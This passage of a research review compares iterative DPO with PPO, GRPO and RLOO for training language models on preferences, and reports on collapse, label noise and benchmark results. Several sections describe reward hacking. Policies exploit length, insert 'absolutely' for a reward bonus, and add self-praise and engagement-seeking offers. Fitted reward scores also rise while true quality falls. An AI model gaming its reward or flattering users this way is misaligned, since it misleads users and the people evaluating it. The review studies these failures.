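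Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly. With iterative DPO, Mistral-7B's best score on school mathematics was 71.0 per cent, up from 61.8 after the initial fine-tuning. Meanwhile its solutions became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Correct solutions also lost variety, so the model making fewer kinds of mistake can't fully explain the decline. Wu and colleagues call this combination of rising accuracy and falling variety self-improvement reversal.

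The initial fine-tuned model missed some problems that the trained model solved, but it solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. This suggests that training mostly made the model choose correct answers it could already write. The test is convincing for mathematics but weak for the five-option general-knowledge questions, because random guessing would almost certainly find the right answer in 64 attempts.

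Wu and colleagues then gave models trained on school mathematics a harder algebra test with five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. The researchers conclude that the gains came at the expense of hard problems. But their measure divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level, so it can rise even when accuracy improves at both levels. If accuracy rose from 40 to 60 per cent on easy problems and from 10 to 12 per cent on hard ones, the measure would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

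The labels in this experiment came from known solutions rather than people's preferences, so neither a biased judge nor disagreement between people can explain the loss of variety. The theory of strongly ordered preferences suggests that variety falls because repeated training on the same contrast keeps moving probability towards the answers that already win.

### Errors that build up between rounds

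A preference judge makes mistakes, and DPO can over-optimise within a single round. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied one round on fixed data and attribute part of the over-optimisation to the flaw in the earlier three-answer example, where a policy that mostly gives an answer nobody compared can have just as low a loss. In a small artificial task, DPO, IPO and a related loss all moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data.

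Models trained with these methods learn to exploit response length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models relied on length more heavily. They also found that a length penalty did not stop over-optimisation, so other features must contribute. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, report that models exploit length even more when preference optimisation runs in rounds.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested whether random labelling errors also build up. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, replacing the reference model with the latest policy each time. They used a reward model to rank the new answers, then flipped a set share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

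| Labels flipped | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Latest policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| None | Merged | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Latest policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO was still improving in round 3. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, it declined by 1.8 points on about 1,000 prompts, which could be chance. On prompts from a different dataset, the win rate fell from 57.4 to 51.1 per cent, which is less likely to be chance.

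By contrast, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the policy kept improving for three rounds with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. This is probably because they flipped labels in the data used to fit the judge, which could average out random mistakes before labelling any new answers. Fu and Xue flipped the judge's decisions instead, so the mistakes went straight into training in every round.

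The merged reference model in the table combines the weights of policies from all the rounds so far. The method freezes those policies and learns how much each should count, so that the merged model gives preferred answers higher probabilities than rejected ones. An entropy term stops the merged model from relying entirely on one policy. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a simple average of the policies also prevented the win rate from falling in round 3, but the win rate reached only 63.7 per cent. Merging helped with clean labels too, so it does more than protect against labelling noise.

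### A rise and collapse within one run

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without PPO's value network or clipped update. A program checked each solution and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one run of the larger model, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

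That run used a single random seed, so it illustrates the pattern of the failure but not its usual size. Further experiments divided training into ten stages of 20 steps and used several seeds. The same rise and fall appeared at both model sizes, and penalising changes to the model did not prevent it.

Lin compared several remedies. One was an early-stopping rule that carried forward the best saved version from each stage and limited the next stage to three steps more than the previous one had needed to reach its peak. After ten stages, the larger model solved 11.8 per cent of problems under plain REINFORCE, 22.2 per cent under REINFORCE with early stopping, and 20.7 per cent under GRPO without early stopping. GRPO ended higher than plain REINFORCE because it preserved more of the gains from one stage to the next. Within each stage, the score still fell by about 17 points from its peak under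 GRPO, as it did under plain REINFORCE.

GRPO with early stopping averaged 17.0 per cent over three seeds. Two seeds beat the GRPO average, but the third collapsed in the final stage. For the smaller model, a rule that used records of earlier stages to decide what to keep raised the final score from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent, slightly more than early stopping did. The rule did not clearly help the larger model.

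The reward came from a code checker and the training score fell, so over-optimisation of a learned score cannot explain the collapse. In preference training too, repeated updates can damage a policy even when the judge is accurate. The collapse may differ in speed and size, however, because iterative DPO trains on contrasting pairs, measures the policy against a reference model and uses fixed data within each round.

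Detecting a collapse would also be harder with preferences. Lin's stopping rule relied on a trustworthy score for every step. A reward model might keep giving high scores to a policy whose answers were getting worse, so developers would need human labels or an independent judge to find when answer quality peaked.

### Evidence that repetition often changes little

Training on a model's own output does not always strengthen its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for people, and trained each new model on text from the last. Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed at the same level or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, the trait clearly grew stronger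 in only 12 of 270 runs.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its data. If a model gives optimistic answers 30 per cent of the time, a second model that perfectly imitates its answers will do the same. DPO instead learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. If the optimistic answer is always preferred, every round of training makes optimistic answers more likely, even when the model already gives them most of the time.

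The DPO results were different. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newer version. When each cycle continued from the previous weights and used them as the reference model, which corresponds to α = 1, the traits reliably grew stronger and in some runs became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, amplification occurred in only one configuration, which had a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

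Roe and colleagues therefore provide little reassurance about iterative DPO, although their title might suggest otherwise. Their results fit the theory's prediction that a moving reference model lets small preferences accumulate. Simple entropy collapse does not explain the results, because the variety of the model's next words at first increased as the traits grew, then fell in the runs where the text became incoherent. The experiments also measured traits rather than answer quality, and no judge compared the answers.

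Supervised training on a model's own output can still fail for another reason, which Xie and Hu (2026) describe in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Rare kinds of text disappear when each generation learns only from the last, and chance alone can cause this. A type of answer that makes up 1 per cent of the output has a 74 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 30, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance with a sample of 1,000. Roe and colleagues likewise found that traits persisted better with larger samples, in some runs for at least 20 cycles.

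### Matching remedies to causes

Anchoring the reference model addresses drift most directly. In the three-way cycle with a = 0.3 and ηλ = 4, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the total from 1.29 to 0.97, just below the threshold for oscillation. Anchoring also limits how far the penalty can weaken over many rounds. However, a policy tied to a poor starting model may stop improving too soon.

Mixing in answers from a fixed source weakens the feedback that causes oscillation. If η is 4 and α is 0.9, halving the on-policy share from 100 to 50 per cent lowers the total from 1.29 to 0.93. But mixing has no effect on the two-answer example, where the preferred answer gains the same amount whatever the developers sample. Real text can also restore rare kinds of answers that a model has stopped producing. Xie and Hu report that adding real data in every generation, instead of replacing it with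 synthetic data, can reduce model collapse.

Merging past policies suits noisy labels because a mistake in one round then has less influence on the next reference model. It cannot remove a bias the judge has in every round, because every merged policy will have learned it. Fu and Xue tested only one 3-billion-parameter model for three rounds, so their results don't cover longer training.

Proximal penalties limit how far the policy moves in one round. *Iterative Preference Optimization with Proximal Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding such a penalty to iterative training. Smaller steps should help when large updates overshoot. In Chen and colleagues' model, though, a penalty measured only from the previous policy has the same long-run problem as α = 1. It slows the drift without stopping it, so developers would also need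 a fixed reference policy. The equilibrium method Nash Prox uses both a proximal penalty and a fixed reference policy.

Early stopping works whatever causes performance to decline, provided that developers can recognise when it has peaked. It keeps the best policy found so far, but training can still collapse if it continues, as it did in the GRPO run.

### How PPO's failures compare

Standard RLHF has a single optimum when the reward model and reference model are fixed, so cyclic preferences cannot keep moving the target. The target can move if developers refit the reward model on the policy's latest answers, because the reward model's ranking depends on which answers people compare. Even with both models fixed, PPO can fail to reach the optimum because of a bad value network, unsuitable settings or software bugs.

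Over-optimisation affects both approaches, and Gao and colleagues observed it in reinforcement learning even with a fixed reward model. Refreshing the reference model adds to the risk in iterative DPO, but a PPO run with a very small β can move just as far from its starting point.

A PPO run may collapse within tens of steps, so developers have to monitor it continuously. Iterative DPO runs in rounds, and after each one developers can test the policy on independent labels and return to an earlier version if it has got worse. This helps only if the damage builds up slowly enough to catch between rounds.

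Lin found collapse with REINFORCE and GRPO, which are closer to PPO than to DPO. Fu and Xue found a decline with iterative DPO under artificial noise. Neither study compared PPO with iterative DPO. A fair test of stability would train both on far more than three rounds of data, with the same judge, several seeds and comparable distances from the original model.

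## Which methods give the better final model

Researchers have rarely compared PPO and iterative DPO over many rounds, but they have often compared finished models after an ordinary amount of training. Reinforcement learning wins most of these comparisons. Its lead ranges from under 1 point to nearly 20, and it disappears under some judges and measures.

### PPO against DPO on equal data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by using each to train Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO learned from the same comparisons as PPO's reward model, and PPO used prompts from that dataset. The study cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 comparisons and tested the finished models on 11 benchmarks. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

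| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

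PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, but of the four categories shown, only coding improved on every dataset. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to prefer more toxic answers. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 under DPO and to 79.4 under PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly less safe on average. Models trained with PPO were also much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

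PPO scored 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but its average for instruction following, the category that includes this test, was only 0.1 points higher. The category also includes the first AlpacaEval, where PPO tended to do better too, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey simple rules such as avoiding commas. PPO must therefore have scored about 3 points lower than DPO on IFEval, or more, although it tended to do better when a model judged the answers.

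The data mattered more than the algorithm. DPO trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, while PPO trained on any of the other four datasets averaged at most 58.7. Changing the reward model had little effect on the overall average. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58, but its overall average by only 0.6 points. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a larger mixture of data, scored 79.8 on RewardBench against 61.0 for the original, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse overall.

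### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline and iterative DPO. In their dialogue experiment, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to offline DPO's on 42 per cent of prompts and DPO's on 30 per cent, with ties on the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won on 36 per cent and lost on 28 per cent. A separate reward model gave offline DPO a score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so iteration closed about three fifths of the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

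A second experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Training favoured the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Iterative DPO gave safe answers 86.7 per cent of the time after one round and 99.9 per cent after four, about the same as PPO, but its helpfulness hardly changed. On a scale where the dataset's official model scores 0, iterative DPO ended at −2.96, while PPO from the same starting model reached 4.47. The DPO loss can produce more helpful answers. One round on the original data, with pairs of two unsafe answers removed, scored 2.46, though only 80.8 per cent of the answers were safe.

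The methods differed most on competitive programming, where test cases replaced the reward model. For APPS, iterative DPO sampled five programs per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 per cent of the introductory problems before this training and 34.2 per cent after it, compared with 44.4 per cent after PPO. On CodeContests, a harder set, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO and 22.4 per cent after PPO. Offline DPO produced meaningless code and solved none.

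These results depended on tuning. Before Xu and colleagues improved their PPO set-up, it solved 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, which would have put iterative DPO first. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from either method. Iterative DPO was also at a disadvantage on APPS because, when none of the five sampled programs worked, the preferred answer was a solution from the dataset, which the policy may have been very unlikely to write. DPO tends to do badly on such data.

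### The same prompts and the same reward model

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) mainly studied whether models should reason before answering everyday requests. They trained models with DPO, PPO and GRPO, using the same reward model and the same set of about 7,500 prompts. Each method sampled eight answers per prompt, or about 60,000 in total. All of DPO's answers came from the starting model, so DPO ran for a single round.

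The models in the table each had a short supervised fine-tuning and answered without reasoning first. The chat score is the average of AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length), Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) and WildBench, which has a scale from −100 to 100.

| Starting model | Measure | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 7.1 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| | IFEval | 50.5 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 36.8 |
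| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat | 12.0 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| | IFEval | 46.6 | 44.7 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chat | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |
| | IFEval | 70.8 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | 17.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| | IFEval | 61.6 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 63.0 |

In chat, GRPO beat DPO by 10 to 13 points and PPO beat it by 6 to 11. These leads are much larger than PPO's in 2024. On IFEval the order reverses for both Llama models, with DPO about 9 points ahead of PPO and further ahead of GRPO. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, whose scores do not reliably reflect whether an answer obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas". The methods that optimised those scores most strongly in chat lost the most on IFEval. The study did not compare the models at equal KL distance, so they may also have moved different distances from their starting points.

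PPO's lead over DPO also depended on the starting model. When training began from Qwen2.5-7B without any prior fine-tuning, DPO raised the chat score from −19.8 to 0.9 and GRPO raised it to 23.5, but PPO lowered it to −22.0. When training began from the Llama model, also without prior fine-tuning, DPO barely helped, while PPO and GRPO each raised the score by more than 35 points.

### Repeated rounds against reinforcement learning

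Few recent comparisons include iterative DPO. One that does comes from mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 23.6 per cent on three tests. Iterative DPO raised this to 48.8 per cent, PPO to 52.5 and GRPO to 56.3. So iterative DPO can make large gains from checked answers, unlike in the programming experiments.

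PPO led iterative DPO by 8 points on Minerva Math, one of the three tests, and this accounted for about three quarters of its overall lead. PPO led by 3 points on another test, and the two methods scored about the same on the third. A much simpler method called RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its own correct answers, scored 52.3, so the lack of a value network or policy gradient does not necessarily explain iterative DPO's deficit. Iterative DPO also ran on different software, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had written for the Online-DPO-R1 project. In that project, PPO had a similar lead of about 5 points.

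Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found the opposite order. They used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, both to label or score training answers and to test the results. Their reinforcement learning method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with RLOO beat the starting model 77.9 per cent of the time. Iterative DPO beat the starting model 68.0 per cent of the time after one round, 76.1 after two and 83.0 after three.

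The two methods did not use the same amount of data. Iterative DPO went through 320,000 prompts over three rounds, about 50,000 of them twice. It updated its reference model each round, while RLOO kept one fixed. Sun and colleagues also ran three rounds of their own online method, which fits the policy's implicit rewards to the judge's scores on fresh answers. At 70 billion parameters, its win rate after one round was 85.7 per cent, against 75.9 for an offline version. After three rounds the two versions were almost equal, at 90.1 and 90.3. Sampling answers in rounds may therefore be enough to match online training if there are several rounds and the judge is accurate.

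The table collects the direct comparisons. The last column gives reinforcement learning's lead in percentage points.

| Study | Policy | Training judge | Measure | Iterative DPO | Reinforcement learning | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Reward model | Prompts on which GPT-4 prefers each | 28% | PPO 36% | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | Test cases | Introductory APPS problems solved | 34.2% | PPO 44.4% | 10.2 |
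| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | Test cases | CodeContests problems solved | 3.2% | PPO 22.4% | 19.2 |
| *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer checker | Average on three mathematics tests | 48.8% | PPO 52.5% | 3.7 |
| *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer checker | Average on three mathematics tests | 48.8% | GRPO 56.3% | 7.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 340B reward model | Win rate against the starting model | 83.0% | RLOO 77.9% | −5.1 |

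None of these comparisons clearly gives every method the same judge, prompts and computing time. The closest from 2026 is *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, which gave three iterative methods the same reward model, 20,000 prompts per round and three rounds. The methods still used different amounts of computing, and the study included neither PPO nor GRPO. The evidence on whether PPO beats well-run iterative DPO for chat models judged on human preferences therefore comes mostly from one 2024 dialogue experiment, which found an 8-point gap.

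### When the training judge is only an approximation

Online training has its largest advantage in experiments that let it use the true judge, which developers using standard RLHF do not have. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained reward models on the same labelled pairs that offline DPO had used. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as decided by the true judge.

| Policy | Offline DPO | RLOO with a fitted reward model | RLOO with the true judge |
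|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 70.5% | 57.3% | 77.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 81.7% | 52.6% | 78.5% |

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with a fitted reward model did much worse than offline DPO on the same labels. This conflicts with Ivison and colleagues' results, in which PPO with fitted reward models did slightly better than DPO. One difference is that Sun and colleagues sampled DPO's pairs from the starting policy, which suits DPO, whereas Ivison and colleagues used public datasets. Sun and colleagues' reward models may also have been poor, as they call their fitting method naive and leave better methods to future work. Their RLOO training was also unstable, and several of the 70-billion-parameter runs crashed.

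During this training, the fitted reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. A study that also used the fitted model for testing would have reported steady progress and ranked the methods in the opposite order. Related judges can also share mistakes, which is a risk in experiments like Rosset and colleagues', where versions of GPT-4 were the judges in both training and testing.

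Bhaskar and colleagues showed how quickly a policy learns to exploit such a mistake in the reward. They added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the share of answers with that word rose from 3 to 95 per cent in the model that did not reason first, and the model that did reason first reached that level sooner.

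### Length, style and what people prefer

Real reward models have less obvious weaknesses. In Bhaskar and colleagues' study, GRPO made the non-reasoning Llama-3.1-8B model's answers longer by an average of 166 words and nearly seven bullet points. The share of answers ending with an offer of further help, which keeps the user talking, rose by 18 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise such as "comprehensive" rose by 11. A length adjustment corrects for the added words but not for the self-praise.

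*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* says that DPO is particularly prone to length bias because it lacks the smoothing effect of a separate reward model. These GRPO results show that a reward model doesn't prevent length bias. Whether the bias is worse in DPO or reinforcement learning probably depends on how much the data or reward model favours long answers, and on how far training goes.

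A small human test suggests that the automatic scores can mislead. The same GRPO model had scored higher than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 (46.7 to 42.0) and on WildBench (33.2 to 16.3), but in a blind comparison on 50 WildBench prompts, people preferred the larger model's answer 60 per cent of the time. That 30–20 split could easily be chance, but it does not support the GRPO model's lead in the model-judged scores. The test did not include the DPO or PPO models, so it does not show whether people would also reverse the order of the training methods.

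Some tests are too noisy to rank methods. Sun and colleagues trained on two sets of prompts, one like the test prompts and one synthetic. Their judge's ratings showed a clear difference on prompts of the first kind. On MT-Bench, a chat test of only 80 questions, scores fluctuated too much during training to show any difference.

### One attempt or a thousand

Which model is better also depends on how many answers the user sees. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves 60 per cent of problems and never solves the rest. The second is better for a user who asks once. With ten attempts at each problem, the first solves about 99.9 per cent of problems, while the second still solves 60 per cent of them.

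Xu and colleagues' early PPO runs show this trade-off on CodeContests. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

| Training | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| PPO with small batches | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| PPO with all three remedies | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

With small batches, PPO was ahead at 10 attempts and behind at 1,000. Whether training helped therefore depends entirely on how many attempts are measured. The remedies removed this conflict, so reinforcement learning can improve accuracy without losing variety. Iterative DPO also loses variety, as Wu, Li and Liu's mathematics experiments showed, but none of the studies above measured variety for both methods under the same conditions.

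In control tasks, variety can mean several good ways to reach a goal. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* compared GRPO with DPO and a related contrastive loss on a grid world and a driving game. The contrastive methods did poorly at recovering the pretrained model's range of behaviour, and could make the policy worse when the data lacked valid rejected examples. Adding an imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some settings. These tasks differ greatly from chat, where rejected answers are easy to collect.

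### Whether distributional methods cost average quality

Most tests of quality use averages, which don't show how well a method protects minorities. Suppose 90 per cent of users belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority. One model satisfies 80 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority, for an average of 76 per cent. Another satisfies 74 per cent of the majority and 70 per cent of the minority, for an average of 73.6 per cent. The first model has the higher average, but the second does better by 30 percentage points for the minority, which is the worst-served group under both models.

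Win rates penalise a policy that reproduces a split of opinion, even if it does so perfectly. On a question that divides people 60/40, such a policy gives the majority answer 60 per cent of the time. Against a policy that always gives the majority answer, those cases are ties, which count as half a win. In the other 40 per cent of cases it gives the minority answer, which a randomly chosen person prefers 40 per cent of the time. Its win rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 46 per cent. A model judge that always sides with the majority would lower this to 30 per cent. A poor score on such questions results from the goal of matching the split and does not measure how well the answers are written.

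A distributional method need not reduce quality on questions where people agree, and the results given earlier show no consistent loss of average quality. Melnyk and colleagues' optimal-transport method scored about 4 points above DPO on AlpacaEval, risk-averse scoring had little effect on average ratings or helpfulness, and Nash Prox narrowly beat online DPO. However, the optimal-transport and risk-averse experiments did not train policies on known, conflicting preferences, so they do not show how much protecting a minority's preferences would reduce average quality.

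Equilibrium methods can also make a model worse. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, models trained with INPO, an existing method, scored below the starting model on all four chat measures in every run at the largest step size tested. Models trained with the paper's own method stayed above the starting model at that step size. Because one reward model supplied all the preferences, this result is more about sensitivity to tuning than about how the methods handle conflicting preferences.

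The methods designed most directly to serve different groups have the least evidence on average quality. Ramesh and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on survey answers, and Yao and colleagues measured how closely GDPO matched a country's opinions. Neither measure shows how well the same model would write an email or explain a proof. Jo's model lost some general knowledge after training on opinion polls, but it had only about a billion parameters. To find out how much protecting a minority lowers average quality, researchers would have to report group results and ordinary chat and reasoning scores for the same model, and compare them with those of a standard RLHF model trained on the same data.

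### What released models use

Some developers have disclosed which method they chose. Sun and colleagues describe the preference training of several open models.

| Model | Year | Method | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct (Nvidia) | 2024 | Offline, with a loss close to DPO's | Reward model |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Offline training in rounds | New human comparisons in each round |
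| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (Nvidia) | 2024 | RLOO | Reward model |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | GRPO | Chiefly answers that a program can check |

Nemotron-4's loss, which Sun and colleagues later extended into their own online method, fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to those of a separate reward model. Like DP3O, it therefore uses the size of a preference as well as its direction. For all four models, this training followed supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

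DeepSeek-R1 is the only 2025 model in the table. Its success is weak evidence for standard RLHF because its training used checked answers in place of most human comparisons. The other three models show that no single method was dominant by 2024. Nvidia used an offline loss for one model and reinforcement learning for another in the same year.

Sun and colleagues draw a rule from these recipes and their own experiments. Developers with a strong reward model or an automatic checker should train online and repeat the process. Those who can pay for many human labels should train offline in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. The rule is consistent with the failure of the reward models they fitted, but it doesn't cover the many developers who have one fixed set of human comparisons, no strong reward model and no budget for more labels. For these developers, Sun and colleagues say only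 that offline methods can be competitive.
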